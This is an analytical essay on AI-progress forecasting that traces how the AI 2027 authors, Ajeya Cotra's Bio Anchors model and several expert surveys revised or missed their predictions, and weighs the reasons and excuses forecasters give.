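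Nobody can observe whether a company would have built a Superhuman AI Researcher without the restriction. The closest test may come when a restriction ends. If time horizons doubled every four months before a law, every eight months under it, and every four months again soon after its repeal, it would be hard to attribute the slowdown to anything but the law. Researchers would have to exclude the first few months after the repeal, when companies might quickly try ideas they had saved up. If the doubling time stayed at eight months long after that, the law probably wasn't the main reason for the slowdown.

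## How the AI 2027 authors revised their forecasts

None of the AI Futures Project's median dates for a major milestone has passed yet, so nobody knows how its members would explain missing one. But they have revised the dates several times and published their reasons. The table shows the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave each milestone a 50% chance of arriving.

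| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| Late 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | – | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | Rebuilt model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
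| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Reading down a column can be misleading because the milestone changes from row to row. Kokotajlo's August forecast for an Automated Coder gives a similar date to his November forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build. For the Superhuman AI Researcher alone, his date moved forward by roughly a year or more, and Lifland's by about three years.

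Lifland's date for a single milestone, by contrast, must have moved somewhat more than the table's change from 2030 to mid-2032, because the earlier forecast was for a superhuman coder and the later one was for an Automated Coder, which is easier to achieve. AI Futures Project defines a superhuman coder as one that would match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. An Automated Coder only has to be worth more to the company than its human engineers. The forecasts from August onwards also include an exception for a slowdown, which the earlier ones didn't clearly have.

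### How 2027 became 2030

In the scenario, AI automates all coding in early 2027 and the intelligence explosion follows late that year, according to AI Futures Project's *Our first project*. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since 2022, but in February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. His main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who had estimated how long AI would take to master a benchmark and then to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real coding work. Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that the team kept the scenario centred on 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

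That decision later made a change in Kokotajlo's forecast look larger than it was. In late 2025 he wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and gave a new date of around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The new date was three years after the one in the title, but only two years after his own median at publication. He pointed out in the same message that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 all along. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining this to the scenario's website on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after they published the scenario.

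In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus treated the new date as a collapse of the whole forecast. He had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out, and he now complained that American policy and much of the economry were based on a fantasy. Marcus wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was also angry about having been misled.

Marcus has a point about the title. If officials thought the authors expected AGI in 2027, it was partly because the authors had put that year in the title of a document the vice-president was talking about. Marcus also concluded that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and "never was", but a median of around 2030 doesn't imply that. Even Lifland, whose median the following month was mid-2032, gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027.

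### The December 2025 model

At the end of 2025 the group published a rebuilt model. With Lifland's central estimates, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
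| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of those five years came from AI progress being slower than the old model had predicted. Most of the change came from faults the forecasters found in their own work. The slower progress that Kokotajlo mentioned on X was real, but readers were mostly wrong to take the later dates as a sign of it.

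The two years in the second row come partly from mistakes. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, so a permanent doubling of research effort shouldn't double the rate of progress forever. In the old model it did, which the group says it hadn't noticed. The old model also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder existed. If a superhuman coder would make research 16 times as fast, an AI halfway there would already make it four times as fast, because each equal step of progress multiplied the speed by the same amount. The new model gives a lower figure for AIs at that stage. Half of the difference came from a bug, and the rest from a more cautious choice of method.

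A pseudonymous physicist called titotal had published a long technical critique of the original model on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2025. One of titotal's targets was the model's option for faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Under this rule, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If the first one takes 4.5 months, all of them together take

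4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This makes the forecast surprisingly insensitive to measurements of how good AI is today. If AI's time horizon must double ten times to reach the milestone, it will get there in about 29 months. If the current time horizon is one-sixteenth as long, AI needs four more doublings, but these add only about five months. They would add 18 months if the doubling time stayed constant.

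The group kept faster-than-exponential growth in the new model. It argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point. That seems right, but it doesn't establish when growth becomes faster than exponential. Kokotajlo tried steady exponential growth with his other estimates unchanged and got an Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than with faster-than-exponential growth. Using the recent doubling time of about four months moved that date up to 2030.

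Kokotajlo also wrote that the model clashed with his intuition that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. Unlike Tetlock's hedgehogs, who tended to do the reverse, he accepted a result that implied his best-known work was too aggressive.

He also listed some of the evidence that would change his mind. He would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends kept up their pace, but he thought it more likely than not that they would slow within a year or two. Companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning since 2024, and he didn't think they could keep doing so at the same rate. He would also treat AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less as evidence for longer ones.

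### The lower threshold of April 2026

The trends didn't slow, and three months later Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, as Kokotajlo had said he would. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons. They had switched to METR's larger collection of tasks, added results for three newer models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. The new tasks and models were much of the reason for the shorter doubling time.

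In the fourth change, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the test score an Automated Coder would get. This looks suspicious because it seems to move the finish line closer, but he didn't change the definition of an Automated Coder. The lower estimate accounts for about six of the roughly 18 months by which his date moved.

Whether the six-month change was justified depends on why Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, had impressed him. If it was more useful for real work than its time horizon suggested, then models with a given time horizon are more useful than he had thought, and lowering the threshold makes sense. If it impressed him because its time horizon was long, he counted the same evidence twice, since that result had already helped to shorten his estimate of the doubling time. The update mentions only the model's "impressiveness", which could mean either.

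Two facts count in Kokotajlo's favour. In December, before he had a reason to want a lower threshold, he had asked whether a horizon of one month might be enough or whether AI would need 100 years. And the update lists no threshold cut for Lifland, whose date moved at least as far. But a threshold this uncertain gives a forecaster a lot of freedom. One month and 100 years are about ten doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, choosing one over the other shifts the forecast date by almost three and a half years. Kokotajlo would have a stronger case if he had said which model results would make him raise the threshold again.

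That month FutureSearch also moved its date earlier, but only from 2032 to 2031. It had always put less probability on an early arrival than the AI Futures team did. In the year to April 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved from 2028 to about 2030 and back to 2028. FutureSearch's single change looks steadier, but its forecast allowed for government action, so some of its caution was about politics.

### Two new methods in August 2026

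By August the group had partly solved the threshold problem by relying less on time horizons. Its preferred method now extrapolated coding uplift, and people disagree much less about how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's central guess for this uplift was 20x, while the full model gives 32x. With his five-month doubling time, that difference shifts the forecast by only three and a half months.

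Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what date the model would calculate from them. In a footnote, though, AI Futures Project admits that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, except that Lifland had seen what the simplified uplift model predicted before he set his uplift estimates. This makes the agreement between the methods weaker evidence than it appears, at least in Lifland's case.

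In the August revision, Kokotajlo moved the model's date for an Automated Coder only one month earlier, to account for how closely events were following *AI 2027*.

### Grading the scenario

To work that out, the group had compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and calculated a pace multiplier for each. The scenario began in April 2025 and reached an Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. If events move at a fraction p of the predicted pace, the milestone arrives 1.75/p years after April 2025. That date depends heavily on how one averages the multipliers to get p.

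| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Implied date of an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average over categories, February 2026 | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February 2026 | December 2027 |
| 75% | Mean over individual predictions, February 2026, and the group's working figure in August | End of July 2027 |
| 84% | Median over individual predictions, February 2026 | End of April 2027 |

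The February figures all come from the same 15 predictions. Seven of these were about computing power, so averaging over individual predictions gives nearly half the weight to computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first and then across categories.

The choice of averaging method can change the conclusion. Suppose that all seven computing predictions are exactly on pace, and that four other categories each have two predictions running at half pace. The mean is 73% over the 15 predictions but 60% over the five categories. Someone who favours the first method can say that the scenario is about three-quarters right on speed, while someone who favours the second can say that it is badly behind.

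Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that computing power deserves less weight because the main uncertainty is how capable an AI a given amount of it will produce. The argument is good, and it made their own scenario look worse. They then lengthened the estimate further by allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After they allowed for the slower growth, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

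One of AI 2027's clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI fixes real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. In a survey, they predicted a score of 88% for the end of 2025, and the result was 81%.

The result for time horizons depends on which predicted path is used for comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared METR's results with a typical path from their original model, chosen from those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and found that AI was moving at 1.04 times the predicted pace. But their published graph had shown a steeper path by mistake. Compared with that path, AI was moving at only 0.66 times the predicted pace.

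The 1.04 figure is the right one for judging the model, because the model didn't predict the steeper line, while 0.66 is the right one for judging what the group told the public. The group published both. If it had replaced the graph without saying so and reported only the higher figure, readers would have had no way of knowing that the public forecast had been much too fast.

In August, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and worked mainly with 75%. Part of the increase may come from changes in scoring. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also began to score public and internal AI systems separately on how much they speed up research. Leaving out old predictions is sensible for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it would be a mistake when judging the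 forecasters, because old misses are still part of their record.

Second Thoughts makes a more damaging criticism of the 65% figure. By the group's own estimate, AI had sped up research by only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and the average looked respectable mainly because of measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. This shortfall mattered most because the scenario's rapid finish depends on AI speeding up research. One AI 2027 author replied that AI companies' revenue, another sign of practical usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction.

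The group attributed the low figure to having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which meant the scenario had started too high. This explains some of the gap, but the gap is no less an error.

The scenario's predictions about politics and society were less accurate than its predictions about technology. It predicted that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group conceded that this had apparently not happened. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other, whereas the scenario had put the leader three to nine months ahead. The group called its prediction about public awareness of AI its biggest error, but wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure awareness, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. The group may well be right, but it questioned the survey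 only after the prediction had failed.

### The surprise of November 2026

In November the group moved its forecast dates earlier because METR's report implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress far more than the group's model had predicted. Lifland and colleagues estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, in August, they had judged that the scenario was moving too fast. The two findings are compatible because the August one averaged many different measures, while the November one covered only how much AI was accelerating progress.

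They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work, or "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", would arrive before 2028.

The earliest of their dates, February 2027, came from simulated runs at the extreme edge of the model, which had given so large a speed-up a very low probability. These runs may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. In a typical one, AI in September 2026 was already as good as the median human researcher at choosing which research to pursue. If real AI was worse than that, February 2027 is too early. When the group instead kept only the runs in which the speed-up had been a modest 1.2 times in May, the dates were later.

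The evidence also weakens the case for the group's largest correction of December 2025, which moved its forecast two years later. The group made that correction because it thought it had overestimated how much AI would help with research before AI could do all the coding. If METR is right, AI is now helping more than the corrected model predicted. The old model was probably closer on this point, but it doesn't deserve much credit because its high figures came partly from a bug.

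Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast date before they knew what was wrong with the model that had produced the old one. They had looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Changing a date this way is reasonable when the evidence is strong, but the new date is harder to trust than one from a repaired model.

Zvi thought the group and others had moved in the right direction but should have done so months earlier. He asked whether people had really needed METR to convince them of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He noted that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

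The group's August post gives some support to this complaint. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that coding uplift was doubling every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo assumed five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's forecast for the year then turned out well below METR's estimate. Kokotajlo did have good reason to discount the surveys, because the employees were probably overestimating their uplift and their company had an interest in seeming to move fast, but in hindsight he seems to have discounted them too much.

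Other critics think the group should move its dates the other way. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters had to rely on theory until OpenAI and Google published their figures on real work, but should now go by the data. He also says that forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate". Naam accused the group of ignoring evidence from AI companies of slow progress in the same month that another critic accused it of ignoring their evidence of rapid progress. Both critics could be right about the companies they looked at, because METR's report covers only Anthropic, while Naam's figures include hardly any from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data.

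### Data, models, errors and criteria

The group's reasons fall into four kinds, and they didn't all push in the same direction.

| Kind of reason | Moved dates later | Moved dates earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Changed data | Slower time horizons than predicted in 2025; lower projections of computing power and staff | Faster time horizons in early 2026; METR's report in November |
| Changed model | Experiments need computing power; a more cautious estimate of AI's help | Uplift and revenue methods, slightly |
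| Corrected error | Missing diminishing returns; the bug in estimating AI's help | None |
| Changed criterion | None | Kokotajlo's lower threshold |

The projections of computing power and staff are an awkward fit, because they are the group's expectations about auxiliary assumptions and not observations.

All the errors in the table had made AI seem closer than it was. In August the group corrected another shortcut in its calculations, which would have made the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder too early. The errors may all run in the same direction by chance, but people also tend to check a calculation less carefully when it gives the answer they expect. The November surprise suggests that the rebuilt model contained at least one mistake in the other direction, which the group hadn't yet identified.

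The group didn't blame government policy for any of these revisions. It didn't attribute the later dates it gave in 2025 to regulation, export controls or a pause by any company. It expected computing power to grow more slowly because of limits on inputs such as chip production, investment and energy. When the Chinese government didn't merge the country's AI projects by the date in the scenario, the group recorded a miss, though it could have argued that a weaker race had slowed everyone down.

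This is a single test of how the group treats such excuses, because its forecast dates moved later only in 2025. In 2026 they moved earlier, so there was no delay to explain.

### Before the first deadline

The 2025 revisions are the best evidence that the authors will change their minds even when doing so could hurt their reputations. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates years beyond 2027, the year in the title of their most famous work, while a White House adviser and a well-known critic were accusing them of having misled people. They also published the errors that had made their model's timelines too short.

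It is less clear from the record whether the revisions improved the forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2028 to around 2030. By August 2026 he was forecasting November 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone that should come somewhat before AGI. If one arrives in 2027, the move to 2030 will have made his forecast worse for about a year, but if none arrives until the 2030s, the 2030 forecast will look like the most accurate he published.

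The group posted its new forecast on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its report, and warned that publishing quickly might have left mistakes in the modelling. In 2025, by contrast, Kokotajlo took months to move his forecast to later dates. METR's report may have been stronger evidence than anything the group saw that year. But the same pattern would appear if the forecasters accepted confirming evidence faster than disappointing evidence, and one example of each isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

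Some of the scenario's predictions can be graded before any of this is settled. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company would be earning $55 billion a year and be worth $2.5 trillion. The original model also implied that AI would by then succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about three working weeks, which is far beyond what METR can reliably measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February that even with such indicators, it would be hard to be very confident at the end of 2026 about whether the rapid phase would begin in 2027. If 2027 passes with no Superhuman AI Researcher and no substantial slowdown, readers will be able to see how far the group moves its dates later, and whether it does so as quickly as it moved them earlier, which took five days.

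## Forecasts that expected AI progress too late

A forecast that is too late fails only when the milestone arrives before the predicted date, whereas a forecast that is too early fails on a date known in advance. Artificial general intelligence hasn't arrived, so no forecast of it has yet been shown to be too late in this way. But people can already check the numbers that went into the older forecasts, and some were far too low. The best-documented case is Bio Anchors, a model that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published in 2020 while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

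### How Bio Anchors arrived at 2050

Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She split the problem into how much computation it would take to train such an AI and when a developer could afford that much.

For the first part she used guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. One started from the computation a human brain performs, and another from all the computation animal brains have performed over the course of evolution. Some versions assumed that the AI would have to plan only seconds ahead, and others weeks or years, which would require much more computation for training. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

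The second part depended on how fast spending on training grows, how fast computing gets cheaper, and how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same result. Multiplying these growth rates gives the growth of effective compute.

Scott Alexander looked back at the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He describes the distance to cover as about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, covering that distance takes

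12 / log₁₀ g years

At 2.5-fold a year, this takes 30 years, or until 2050 if we start from 2020. The real model spread its probability over many possible distances, but its median was also about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036, according to *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022).

### What the post-mortem found

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a new version that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. By Alexander's account, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In February 2025 *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a report card on Davidson's model, compared the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. The model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the measurements implied about 12-fold. This appears to be the report card that Alexander credits to John Crox.

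Alexander puts the measured figure at 10.7-fold. He attributes the miss mainly to Cotra and Davidson underestimating algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when it was 200%. The simple formula, counting from mid-2020, shows how much each error matters.

| Growth in computing power | Growth from better algorithms | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x a year (as forecast) | 1.3x a year (as forecast) | 2050 |
| 1.9x (as forecast) | 3x (actual) | 2036 |
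| 3.6x (actual) | 1.3x (as forecast) | 2038 |
| 3.6x (actual) | 3x (actual) | 2032 |

The 1.9 is Davidson's 2.5 with the contribution of algorithms removed. By these figures, the error in computing power mattered nearly as much as the error in algorithms. Alexander treats the computing power error as minor, but his comparison may contain a mistake, because he gives 3.6x both for the total growth the forecasters expected and for the actual growth in computing power alone.

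Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for a transformative AI that nobody has built. Growth of 200% a year means a halving every seven and a half months, so her adjustment made the estimate less accurate, though the study's figure was also much too slow. Alexander's explanation is that matching a 2012 program had become easy, with few improvements left to find, while many remained at the frontier.

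She had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist called this a weakness, although his main complaint was about something else.

### Does the repaired model predict anything new?

Replacing the growth rates is a legitimate repair, because Epoch AI measured them without assuming anything about when AGI will arrive. But the new rates explain only part of the change in the forecast. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but in the report card those numbers only move the date from about 2040 to late 2034.

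The rest comes from a second change, which the report card calls "more debatable". It assumes that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development. Davidson's model already included an estimate of how much more effective compute full automation needs than slight automation, so this guess also determines the total needed for full automation, and lowers it by a factor of 5,000. The guess may well be right, but like Kokotajlo's lower threshold for an Automated Coder, it is much easier to adjust to suit a forecaster's views than a measured growth rate is.

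Alexander is pleased that the repaired model's date "matches the current vibes". This match is weak support for the model, because many current forecasts draw on the same data from Epoch and METR, and he helped write one of the best known of them.

The report card's own predictions are a better test. Its central scenario was that the revenue of leading AI companies would grow three- to tenfold in 2025, and by Epoch's count it grew nearly fivefold. In its aggressive scenario, by about the end of 2025 AI would outdo human researchers or reach the ceiling on nearly all existing benchmarks, including a very hard mathematics test called FrontierMath. The best score on FrontierMath was 41%, so that scenario was too fast. The report card also predicted that AI's help would barely speed up AI progress in 2026 and 2027. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, the repaired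 model already underestimates this effect, at least for that company.

In a review posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, a reader praises the model for making very few assumptions. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, can enter a different trend. That flexibility helps explain why the model's structure survived, but it also means the structure hasn't passed a hard test, because almost any date fits some set of inputs.

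The claim that progress would follow effective compute fairly smoothly was riskier, and it has held up so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that some new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander sees no sign of one by 2026. Alexander still credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AGI would come before 2050 through either deep learning or something new, and says "it turned out to be the first one". That credit is premature, because neither has produced AGI yet.

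*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends the biological anchors model as a tool for thinking about timelines rather than a complete forecast. On that reading, a wrong date would count less against the model, but it would still count against Cotra's own forecast, because she says her overall view at the time was roughly the same as the model's.

### Cotra's own revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. The first reason she listed was that she had changed her criterion. She had pictured an AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, but now thought an AI that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would soon help build the one she had first pictured. If it made research ten times as fast, ten years of remaining work would take one.

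The argument is reasonable, but it was already available in 2020. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra as saying that her updates came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events, and suspects that her views shifted with those of the people around her. The reader concedes that she revised her forecast before the release of ChatGPT, the event that moved opinion most.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, her *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) called this much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if it could still be measured. METR's tasks have since become too easy for measuring horizons that long, so nobody can tell whether she overcorrected.

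A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Cotra has twice revised her forecast towards faster progress. A few more revisions in that direction would suggest that she updates too little each time, but two are only weak evidence of this.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a larger survey, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so one might expect the group to overestimate progress.

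| | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
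| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern, and underestimated Cybench scores, OSWorld scores and, most of all, revenue. Their FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but that was partly luck. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it. Epoch's own writer also forecast too high, expecting in May 2025 that the score would finish clearly above 50%.

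The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure. The real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion. Respondents could also give a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who is known for aggressive forecasts, underestimated AI spending. Matthews notes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. By April 2026, the year was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

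### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). In late 2025 it asked what the best AI score would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that its median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

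The 33% score on hard problems is less impressive than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the test set contained only 15 such problems, so the model solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more about one time in six.

But the Forecasting Research Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters forecast too low on three other benchmarks, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that this happened again in spring 2026. The median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

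The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours. Even at the pace METR originally estimated, one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by autumn 2027. So the experts must have either expected a marked slowdown or not used the trend at all.

Experts and superforecasters have revised their forecasts only slightly. Over nine months, experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. None of this shows that the experts' median date of 2050 for AGI is too late, because their definition requires an AI to beat the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more than a programming test measures.

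### Sceptical claims about language models

Epoch AI's survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. According to Epoch AI, many forecasters had argued that language models would struggle to develop "truly novel threat vectors", and it thinks they were right about that. But a model could also qualify for the high rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, which they hadn't expected. GPT-5.2 seems to have met this second condition, at least by OpenAI's own assessment.

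In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster withdrew a similar claim after using ChatGPT. He had thought that one type of problem would hold language models back, but now wrote that it was "not a strong barrier". He blamed his own ignorance, because he didn't think ChatGPT had major new abilities. He didn't dispute the test or say that ChatGPT only seemed to have the ability. He said that perhaps he should have trusted his own quantitative model, which had forecast human-level language models by 2030. However, Kokotajlo found after December 2025 that trusting a quantitative model isn't always right.

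Sceptics look likely to be right in at least one major disagreement. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined that prediction precisely enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Early 2027 is now weeks away, and only the most extreme of the AI Futures Project's methods puts even a Superhuman AI Researcher that early.

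Arguments about a forecast can shift from its date to the test behind it, as a dispute about AI's forecasting skill shows. In February 2026 the institute reported that its median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the summary left out much of what the superforecasters had said. By July the institute was claiming that AI had matched the superforecasters, which is slightly short of the milestone of beating them.

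*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) then examined the questions that came with a prediction market's price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none of the 527 forecasters tested beat that price, not even the superforecasters' median. Copying the price would therefore have done about as well as either side's best effort. This objection is strong because it applies equally to the humans and anyone can repeat the calculation.

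### "It was slowed down" and "that doesn't count"

When a milestone arrives earlier than forecast, the forecaster can say that something sped AI up, such as an unforeseen rush of investment, or that what arrived doesn't count as real intelligence. The habit of downgrading an ability once a machine has it is called the AI effect. Forecasters who expected a milestone too soon accept that it hasn't arrived and can say that something slowed it down.

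The excuse that an AI achievement "doesn't count" is harder for outsiders to check than a claim that progress slowed, because it depends on a definition. It is least convincing from someone who used to cite low scores on the same test as proof of AI's limits.

Some disputes over evidence are legitimate rather than excuses. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that people who want clear empirical trends before believing in big changes may no longer have reason to favour late dates. One person replied by asking whether AI companies' revenue and METR's graph are enough to support that conclusion. That question is about how much the evidence proves, and it can be asked without denying that revenue rose.

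A slowdown can also give undeserved credit to a forecaster who expected progress too late. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update noted that she had left out events that might halt AI research, and that 20 years of regulatory delay would make every forecast of this kind look bad. But if governments held AGI back until 2050, the original Bio Anchors model would seem to have been right, even though its estimate of the yearly growth in effective compute was off by a factor of about four.

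No one seems to have counted how often each side makes excuses. The closest evidence is about accuracy. In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of the late forecasters described here revised their views openly, but people who write about their own mistakes are probably less inclined to make excuses than people who don't. Late forecasters also had much more to explain after the progress of 2026, while many early forecasts haven't reached their deadlines yet. A fair comparison would collect dated predictions from both groups, wait until each had a good number of failures, and have judges rate the explanations without knowing which group they came from.
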